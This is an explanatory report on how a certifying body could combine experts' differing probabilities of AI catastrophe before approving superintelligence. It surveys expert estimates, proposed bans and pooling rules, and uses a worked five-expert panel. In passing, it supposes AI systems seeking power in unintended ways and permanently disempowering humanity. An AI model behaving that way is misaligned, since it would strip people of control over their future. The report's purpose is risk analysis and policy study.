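# Combining expert probabilities of AI catastrophe when certifying superintelligence as safe

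## What would be certified, and why combine experts' probabilities?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Some researchers and legislators want to ban building it, and some of them would lift the ban once scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Someone would then have to recognise that agreement and declare a particular system safe enough to build or release. No authority with that job exists, but this report calls it "the certifying body". It would ask experts how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Their answers would probably differ widely, since experts' estimates of the danger from AI in general range from far below 1% to above 50%.

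A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Statisticians have studied these rules for decades. The choice of rule hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but it can determine whether the system is certified when one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a thousand and another puts it above one half. If a certified system then causes a catastrophe, withdrawing its certificate will not undo the harm.

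### The condition in the Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, launched in October 2025. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the first to sign. The one-sentence Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when the public strongly supports doing so and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

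The sentence doesn't specify whose opinion counts as scientific, how large a majority is broad, how small a risk is safe, or who announces that the condition has been met. Neither does the explanatory paragraph published with it. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces that paragraph, which says the purpose was to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A petition can do that without a measuring procedure. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the Institute that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, the condition works like a licensing test, which needs a pass mark and an examiner.

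The condition requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is a stronger claim than that it *can* be. An expert might think a set of safeguards would work if everyone applied them properly, but doubt that everyone would. That expert could accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger one.

One American bill already includes the condition of scientific consensus, though not in its operative part. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the condition to support a halt to the construction of AI data centres. According to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would instead end when a later Act of Congress expressly terminates it.

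### Two bills without an exit

In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills against superintelligence itself. Neither bill adopts the Statement's condition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The pause covers, in general, any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and it lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has made its safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers of advanced systems would then submit plans before development and obtain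 final approval before public deployment. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Under the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. The summary lists no procedure for approving one. An expert board would advise the department, but the summary contains no rule for what happens when the board's members disagree.

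Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The group's draft text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, makes it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It has no licence, expiry date or route to approval, and evidence that a superintelligence would be safe has almost no legal use under it. Under section 7, a developer accused of intentionally working towards such a system cannot use compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. Section 8, on recklessness, goes further by requiring a court that weighs the developer's extra precautions to disregard those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one.

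The draft's definition allows a partial exception. It defines a superintelligent system by its power to do serious damage to national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Mondaq (2026) quotes nearly the same words from the bill as introduced. A developer could therefore argue that the ban does not cover a very capable system that is so confined that it cannot overcome anybody. Somebody would then have to judge how likely the confinement is to fail, which is close to the certifying body's question. The American definition leaves less room for that argument because it covers any system that exceeds human cognition across most domains, however well it is confined.

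The British bill has poor prospects. Private members' bills, which backbench legislators bring without government sponsorship, very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support this one, and the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, the debate on its general principle, was due on 13 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the House of Commons reached it. Burnham has since backed international agreement on four "guardrails", which include independent checks on developers and the ability to step in when a system goes wrong, but no prohibition (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

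So a certifying body would need either a law based on the Statement's condition or a legislature willing to reconsider a permanent ban. In both cases, decision-makers would have to draw a conclusion from a panel of experts who disagree.

### Eliciting, pooling, deciding

The certifying body first elicits a probability from each expert by asking a precisely worded question and recording the answer. It then pools these probabilities using a formula. Finally, it decides whether to issue a certificate by comparing the pooled probability with a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

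Keeping these apart matters because caution can enter at every step, and nobody notices when it enters more than once. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 1% but reports 2% to be safe. The analyst pooling the estimates, also being careful, passes on only the highest number from the panel. Officials then halve the risk they would otherwise have accepted. Each adds a safety margin without knowing about the others, so the resulting refusal rests on a combined margin that no one chose. The same can happen in the other direction if all three discount numbers that sound alarmist.

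Different people are also responsible for different steps. A House of Commons committee has proposed that ministers determine which risks society should accept while the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, supplies technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under that division, elicitation is clearly technical work and the decision is political. Pooling is harder to classify because it looks like arithmetic, but a technician who chooses the formula may in effect determine the outcome.

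### The probability that a certificate needs

Experts who publicly give a probability of AI catastrophe are usually answering a broad question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century. A certifying body needs to know how likely catastrophe is if a particular system is built under particular safeguards. This is a conditional probability, written P(catastrophe | system, safeguards), where the bar means "given".

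The two can differ by a factor of ten or more, in either direction. An overall probability averages the risk across every way the century might go, weighted by how likely each is. The table shows two imaginary forecasters who both assume, for simplicity, that an AI catastrophe can happen only if somebody builds superintelligence.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 40% | 95% |
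| Somebody builds it without the safeguards | 50% | 4% |
| Somebody builds it under the safeguards | 10% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if built without the safeguards | 20% | 40% |
| Catastrophe if built under the safeguards | 1% | 40% |
| **Catastrophe this century, overall** | **10.1%** | **2%** |

The first forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.50 × 0.20 plus 0.10 × 0.01, or 10.1%. The second's is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. But the certificate concerns the risk from the safeguarded system, which the first forecaster puts at 1% and the second at 40%. The second's overall figure is lower because they doubt that anyone will manage to build such a system. A certifying body that pooled the overall probabilities would therefore not be estimating the risk it needs to know.

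The conditional question should name the system, its safeguards, its operator and the period over which experts are to count harm. Otherwise, one expert may picture the safeguards working as designed while another pictures an operator switching them off to save money, and their probabilities will differ partly because they are judging different scenarios. The body may also have to ask twice, before training and again before release. If training is itself dangerous, approval has to come before there is a system to test. Experts can use test results when they answer the second time.

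Refusal also carries risk. Opponents of American restrictions argue that China would keep developing AI anyway. If refusing leaves a 0.4% chance that somebody else causes the catastrophe, a system with a 1% risk adds only 0.6 percentage points. For simplicity, the definitions that follow treat refusal as safe.

### Odds, expected loss and the decision threshold

Odds express a probability p as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25 (4 to 1 against), and a probability of 50% gives odds of 1.

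Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has about −1.39, and 80% has about +1.39. The scale is useful for rare events because it makes proportional changes easier to see than percentages do. Going from 0.1% to 1% and going from 50% to 50.9% are both increases of 0.9 percentage points, but the first makes the event ten times as likely and the second barely changes its probability. In log-odds, the first is an increase of 2.31 and the second is an increase of 0.04.

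Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing £500 is an expected loss of £5.

The decision threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which the body refuses the certificate. One way to derive it is to compare expected loss with expected gain. Let G be what society gains if the system works safely and L what it loses in a catastrophe. Issuing the certificate is worthwhile when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, and the two sides are equal at

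p = G / (G + L).

If the catastrophe is 49 times as bad as the success is good, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At a risk of 1%, the expected gain is 0.99 and the expected loss is 0.49, so the body issues the certificate. At 5%, the expected gain is 0.95 and the expected loss is 2.45, so it refuses. The 49 is only an illustration, and many people would put the loss of humanity's future far higher. If the catastrophe were 999 times as bad as the success is good, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

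### The worked panel

Every calculation from here on uses one hypothetical panel of five experts. All five answered the same conditional question about the same system, and their estimates are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Odds against | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | −6.91 |
| 0.5% | 199 to 1 | −5.29 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | −2.94 |
| 60% | 2 to 3 | +0.41 |

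The 60% is an outlier, an estimate far from the rest of the panel's. It could still be right, since the fifth expert may have seen something that the other four missed.

With a threshold of 2%, three of these experts would issue the certificate and two would refuse it. Deciding by vote would discard most of what the experts reported, although the phrase "broad scientific consensus" suggests doing so. If the fifth expert's probability fell from 60% to 3%, the vote would still be three to two, even though on that expert's view the expected loss would have fallen from 29.4 times the gain from success to about 1.5 times. The vote also depends on the threshold, since four of the five would approve at 10%. Pooling takes into account how high or low each probability is, so each expert's evidence affects the result even if that expert would be outvoted.

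The experts' probabilities don't need to be combined if the threshold is below 0.1%, because every panel member would refuse certification, or above 60%, because every member would approve it. For thresholds in between, the certifying body needs a rule for either combining the five probabilities or choosing whose to use.

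## How far apart are the experts, and what do their numbers mean?

The estimates from the panel in the worked example range from 0.1% to 60%, and the probabilities that real experts have published are even further apart. Those experts seldom answered the same question, so the gap partly reflects how researchers and journalists asked, as well as real disagreement about AI. None of the figures below is the probability the certifying body needs, which is for one particular system under stated safeguards.

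### Surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the newest large survey. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has run the series since 2016, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

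Respondents gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. This is close to the event the certifying body cares about. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to a chart that the commentator Richard Hanania describes, and the highest answers reached 100%.

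The mean exceeds the median because answers can fall at most 10 points below the median of 10% but up to 90 points above it. If everyone in the lower three quarters had answered as high as the quartiles allow, which is 1%, 10% and 25%, they would have contributed (1 + 10 + 25)/4, or 9 percentage points, to the mean. The most worried quarter must therefore have contributed at least the other 9.3 points, which is about half of the mean and requires an average answer of at least 37%.

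The median has a different weakness. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few answers change. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents answered 10% or more. If about two dozen people who said 10% had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%, while the mean would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

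This is a reason not to read too much into the change since the previous survey. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered that survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who received the general question about catastrophe gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats for comparison. Between 2023 and 2024, the median doubled while the mean rose by about two percentage points.

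In 2023 the mean answer was more than three times the median. If those 1,321 answers had been about a system awaiting a certificate, a body with a decision threshold of 10% would have approved the system if it used the median and refused it if it used the mean.

### Studies that count smaller disasters

Another large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts judged over three rounds how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do in the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

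The panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are. The mean was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. When the experts instead assumed that society adopts pragmatic precautions, the mean stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

But an outcome counted as catastrophic in this study if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the Delphi experts to estimate extinction separately, so the 21.5% doesn't show that these experts are more worried about extinction than the AI researchers, whose median was 10%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk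 across the 10% line. Their interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in the panel's mean, and the members' own estimates may be much further apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, uses a higher threshold. For its regular panel of AI experts, it defines a catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, though humanity could recover. The definition excludes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

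The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. For catastrophe by 2050, the medians were 1% and 5%. A body certifying superintelligence would be working in something like the rapid scenario, so averaging the two would understate the risk these experts see in its case.

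### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The same institute ran two earlier studies to find out whether experts would agree if they had time to argue. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular dangers, including AI, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and had incentives to change each other's minds.

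*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a smaller exercise from the spring of 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and paid them to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The table compares the results of all three studies.

| Who answered | Event by 2100, caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
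| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 3% |
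| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 160. These 22 people had agreed on a definition and a date and had read one another's arguments at length, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap. But the institute chose them because they disagreed, so we can learn little from the gap about how common either view is.

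The two groups disagreed much less about a longer period. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could go very badly wrong, but that this would take far longer, leaving people time to respond. That optimism is awkward for a certifying body, because by the time it had an application to consider, superintelligence would have arrived sooner than those sceptics expected. They might then give a much higher number.

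### Individual estimates from 2026

Individual experts attract more attention than surveys. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. He posted this after a colleague resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence, and the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes the post.

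Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that month that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was endorsing a figure already in circulation, so his 10% and Hubinger's are not independent estimates.

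Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that both were speaking in filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

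Low estimates from named experts are harder to find, perhaps because people who think the risk is negligible see little reason to quantify it. The best known comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Press reports in 2024 gave his figure as less than 0.01%, lower than his estimate for an asteroid strike. Irving's 50% is more than 5,000 times as high.

### Definitions and time spans

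Some of these differences arise only because the experts were estimating the probability of different events. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for mass death, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of theirs, though the same people gave both estimates. A body that pooled one expert's probability of extinction with another's probability of a million deaths would be averaging answers to different questions.

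Time spans are just as easy to mix up. Irving gave no date for his 50% in the interview. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but others changed the period when they retold his claim. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article gives the period as "this decade". If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4.4% falls before the end of 2030, so the restatements more than double the yearly risk Hubinger described.

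### Who answers

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University about the dangers of AI asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 50% and a mean of 50.5% before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are more worried than AI researchers in general, although the organisers had also changed the question's wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from.

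Palisade's interviewees are also a selected group. The makers say that they approached people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented.

People disagree about whether the AI Impacts surveys have the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 survey gave an alarmist picture. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but it can't fully rule out that people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it.

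Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not respond. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts got its addresses.

Close agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These 241 similar answers may carry little more information than a few, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which contain the published human estimates. A certifying body could therefore be misled if it treated them as the consensus that human experts have failed to reach.

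### How the question is put

Probabilities this small depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median probability of extinction of 5%. Another group, who saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

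The first median is 750,000 times the second. Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. People who are unsure start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the smallest sensible answer, while the example of lightning makes one in a million feel ordinary. Both formats influence the answers, and the experiment doesn't show which median is closer to the truth.

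Experts know more than the public and may be harder to sway, but a question's wording can still affect their answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, against 5% among those asked about any catastrophe from AI, even though a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader event that includes it. Mentioning loss of control probably made people think of a vivid way for things to go wrong.

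A certifying body could ask each expert for a probability both as a percentage and as "1 in N", and return any answers that conflict. An expert who answers 1% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in the other hasn't yet settled on a probability, and no pooling rule can fix that afterwards.

### Forecasts that already assume regulation

A low estimate may reflect confidence in governments more than confidence in AI. Some members of the 2026 expert panel doubted that a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median probability was 50% that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. It is therefore a mistake, according to a remark on Hanania's page, to infer from a low forecast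 that regulation is unnecessary, because the forecaster may be counting on regulation.

This could make a certifying body's reasoning circular. Suppose an expert reports 0.5% because she expects the body to refuse any dangerous system. The body takes 0.5% as evidence that the system is safe and approves it, which removes the reason for her low number. The body can avoid this by asking for the probability of catastrophe *if it issues the certificate*. Williams's 70% has the opposite problem, since it assumes no regulation and would not apply to a system built under enforced safeguards.

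### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think repairs of this kind don't address the main problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. One is to count past cases, as insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles the creation of superintelligence closely enough. Another is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as physicists can, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgement, and a government that relies on it needs a reason to trust one person's judgement over another's.

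Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build up a meaningful record on events this rare, which would remove the most obvious reason to trust one forecaster over another. For example, two forecasters could each assess 100 unrelated dangers, one giving every danger a 1% chance and the other 0.1%. If none of the 100 happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there would be a 37% chance of that result even if the first were right. A hundred resolved forecasts therefore barely help to show which of the two is more accurate, though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. There is a separate dispute about whether accuracy on everyday questions can stand in for accuracy on AI catastrophe.

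Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly political. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that expressing a guess as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks. Shendruk similarly complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

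One reply, Scott Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), defends subjective probabilities in general. Alexander argues that a number expresses a belief more clearly than "unlikely" does, and that skilled forecasters have shown they can assign useful probabilities to one-off events such as a particular election. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects every probability without a long series of past cases, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that skill at forecasting elections extends to forecasting extinction.

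Another reply is to make the judgement easier to inspect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divided his estimate for the period up to 2070 into six steps. He asked, for example, whether it would become feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and whether systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

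0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The result was about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised it to more than 10%. The six inputs are still judgements, and the arithmetic doesn't make them more reliable. But a critic can now say which input is wrong, and evidence can be applied to each one separately. For example, a test of whether a system's safeguards withstand attack can inform the certifying body's estimate for one step, even if it can't settle the whole question. Two experts who reach 0.1% and 60% by this method can at least find the step where they disagree.

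The strongest reply, for the certifying body, is that declining to use numbers doesn't avoid the issue. If the decision threshold is 2%, an official who approves the system without mentioning probability has still acted as though the risk were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that work across a range of estimates helps when such a policy exists. A cheap precaution may be worthwhile at both 0.1% and 60%, but on the worked panel's figures, issuing a certificate is a good decision at the low end of the range and a terrible one at the high end.

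The remaining dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about new restrictions on AI, and they think the state hasn't justified restricting anyone if nobody can estimate the danger. The Statement on Superintelligence starts with a prohibition, and those who want to lift it must show broad agreement that the system will be safe. If the experts' numbers are worthless, the applicant hasn't shown that. Hinton reasoned similarly when he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that "we should obviously be cautious". Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that nobody can estimate the risk and still object that a legislature had no right to impose the ban. They would then be disagreeing with the legislature, because the law that created the certifying body would also set the burden of proof it applies.

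## What happens when the probabilities are averaged?

The most familiar way to combine the panel's answers is to average them. Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. If expert i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. An expert with a weight of 1 would settle the result alone, and an expert with a weight of 0 would have no influence on it. If the five experts on the worked panel count equally, each has a weight of 1/5.

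| Expert's estimate | Contribution to the average | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.10 points | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.20 points | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.00 point | 7.5% |
| 60% | 12.00 points | 90.1% |
| **Linear pool** | **13.32%** | |

With a threshold of 2%, the certifying body refuses the certificate. Without the fifth expert, the average would have been (0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 5)/4, or 1.65%, and the body would have issued it.

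The same thing happens on any small panel where most estimates are close to zero and one is high. An average can't be lower than the highest estimate multiplied by its weight. Here that product is 12%, so the panel would have exceeded the threshold even if the other four experts had ruled out catastrophe. To bring the average below 2%, the fifth expert would need at least 166 colleagues who were, on average, as optimistic as the present four. Alternatively, the body could cut the fifth expert's weight to less than 0.6%, though it would need a good reason, such as a poor forecasting record.

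*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) shows that the linear pool is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the experts' probabilities. This also helps explain why the outlier matters so much, because squaring penalises large gaps heavily. A pooled figure of 1% would be close to four of the experts' probabilities but 59 points away from the fifth.

### Very low estimates barely count

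Suppose the most optimistic expert finds new evidence and lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001%, a thousandfold reduction. The linear pool falls from 13.32% to 13.30%. The fifth expert could have had the same effect by moving from 60% to 59.9%.

Some forecasters consider this a serious defect, because an expert who gives one in a million presumably has a strong reason for it. Mennen defends it in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so a change from 0.1% to 0.0001% can't reduce it by much, even though the probability falls a thousandfold. Mennen argues that if one expert says 1% or 3% and another says 0.01% or far less, the decision should depend mainly on the first expert's figure, because that expert may know why the low estimate is wrong.

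Mennen adds that averaging limits the damage an unreliable source can do, since no probability can exceed 100%. For rare events, however, an overestimate can still move the average much further than an underestimate can. If the third expert in the worked example mistyped 1% as 0%, the average would fall by 0.2 percentage points, whereas mistyping it as 100% would raise the average by nearly 20.

A commenter on Mennen's post gives an example of how averaging can fail badly. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case that has the same numbers, but where the tenth person should be trusted. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the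 length of the sequence and answer one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and answers one in ten. Because the ten numbers are identical in both cases, no formula that uses only the numbers can give a sensible answer to both.

### When an average is exactly right

Averaging is correct, and more than a rough compromise, when exactly one of several rival accounts is true and the weights are the chances of each. Suppose that either account A is true, in which case the risk is 1%, or account B is true, in which case it is 60%. If A has a 75% chance of being true, the overall risk is

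0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 60% = 15.75%.

Anyone who accepts the three inputs must accept this result, because it follows from the rules of probability. Mennen applies the same reasoning to experts, concluding that you should average their probabilities if one expert is well calibrated and has taken all the available evidence into account, the others' numbers add nothing useful, and you have no idea which expert is the good one, even after seeing their answers. The lottery example breaks the last condition, because anyone who knows how lotteries work can tell from the answer of one in ten that the person giving it is confused.

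Disagreement about AI partly takes this form, because experts often differ over a claim that is either true or false, such as whether safeguards that contain today's systems would also contain one far more capable than its testers. If the certifying body can't tell which side is right, it has to allow for both possibilities.

But an expert's final probability usually allows for both accounts already. In the exercise that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, a sceptic who still answered 0.12% after weeks of argument had considered the worrying account and judged it unlikely to be true.

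Suppose all five experts in the worked panel agree that the risk of catastrophe is 60% if the safeguards fail against a superintelligence and 0.1% if they hold. Their answers then differ only because they disagree about how likely the safeguards are to fail. The fifth expert is certain that they will, and the others put the chance at about 8.2%, 1.5%, 0.7% and zero. Averaging the five answers amounts to giving failure a 22% chance, although four of the five experts put it at 8.2% or less. The body can defend the 22% if it thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but not by saying that there are two accounts and nobody knows which is true.

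Averaging over experts is also different from averaging over accounts. If the four optimists all rely on the same argument, and the body considers it as likely to be right as the fifth expert's, each side should have half the weight. The pooled probability would then be (1.65% + 60%)/2, or 30.8%. Adding more optimists who repeat the argument would lower an average over experts, but it shouldn't lower this figure. The body could avoid some of this problem by asking each expert how dangerous the system would be under each account and, separately, how likely each account is to be true. Carlsmith's division of the risk into steps makes such questions easier to write.

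### Arguments from betting

Mennen also uses betting to argue for averaging probabilities. If a ticket pays £100 when some event happens, you might be willing to buy it for £1 or sell it for £10, but not to trade at any price in between. Your probability is therefore somewhere between 1% and 10%. One reason for the gap is that a person who wants to trade with you may know something you don't. If you think their knowledge is equally likely to move you to 1% or to 10%, the ticket is worth £5.50 to you now, the average of £1 and £10. Averaging the log-odds instead would give a probability of 3.2%, and if you sold tickets at £3.20, you would expect to lose £2.30 on each.

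This is the earlier argument about rival accounts, restated with money at stake. It supports averaging two experts' probabilities if you expect that a full investigation would lead you to agree with one of them, but not if you expect it would lead you to a different view.

*A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018), also by Pettigrew, gives a different betting argument, which doesn't assume that any of the experts is right. It shows that if a group's pooled probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, the group will regard some set of bets as fair even though every member expects the set to lose money. This never happens when the group uses a weighted average, also called a linear pool.

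For a single yes-or-no event, the argument only rules out pooled probabilities outside the range of the experts' estimates, which is 0.1% to 60% in the worked example. Any number in that range is a weighted average of the estimates for some choice of weights. The argument rules out more when the experts answer several connected questions. For example, they might estimate separate probabilities for two kinds of catastrophe, human extinction and a permanent loss of control that people survive.

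| | Extinction | Survivable loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Expert B | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| A rule that leans towards the lower figure | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Linear pool | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The rule in the third row puts the total risk at 6%, although both experts put it at 8%. This happens even though its figure for each column of harm looks reasonable on its own, since 3% lies between 2% and 6%. A body that used the rule would charge £6 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a catastrophe, while both of its advisers would value that ticket at £8.

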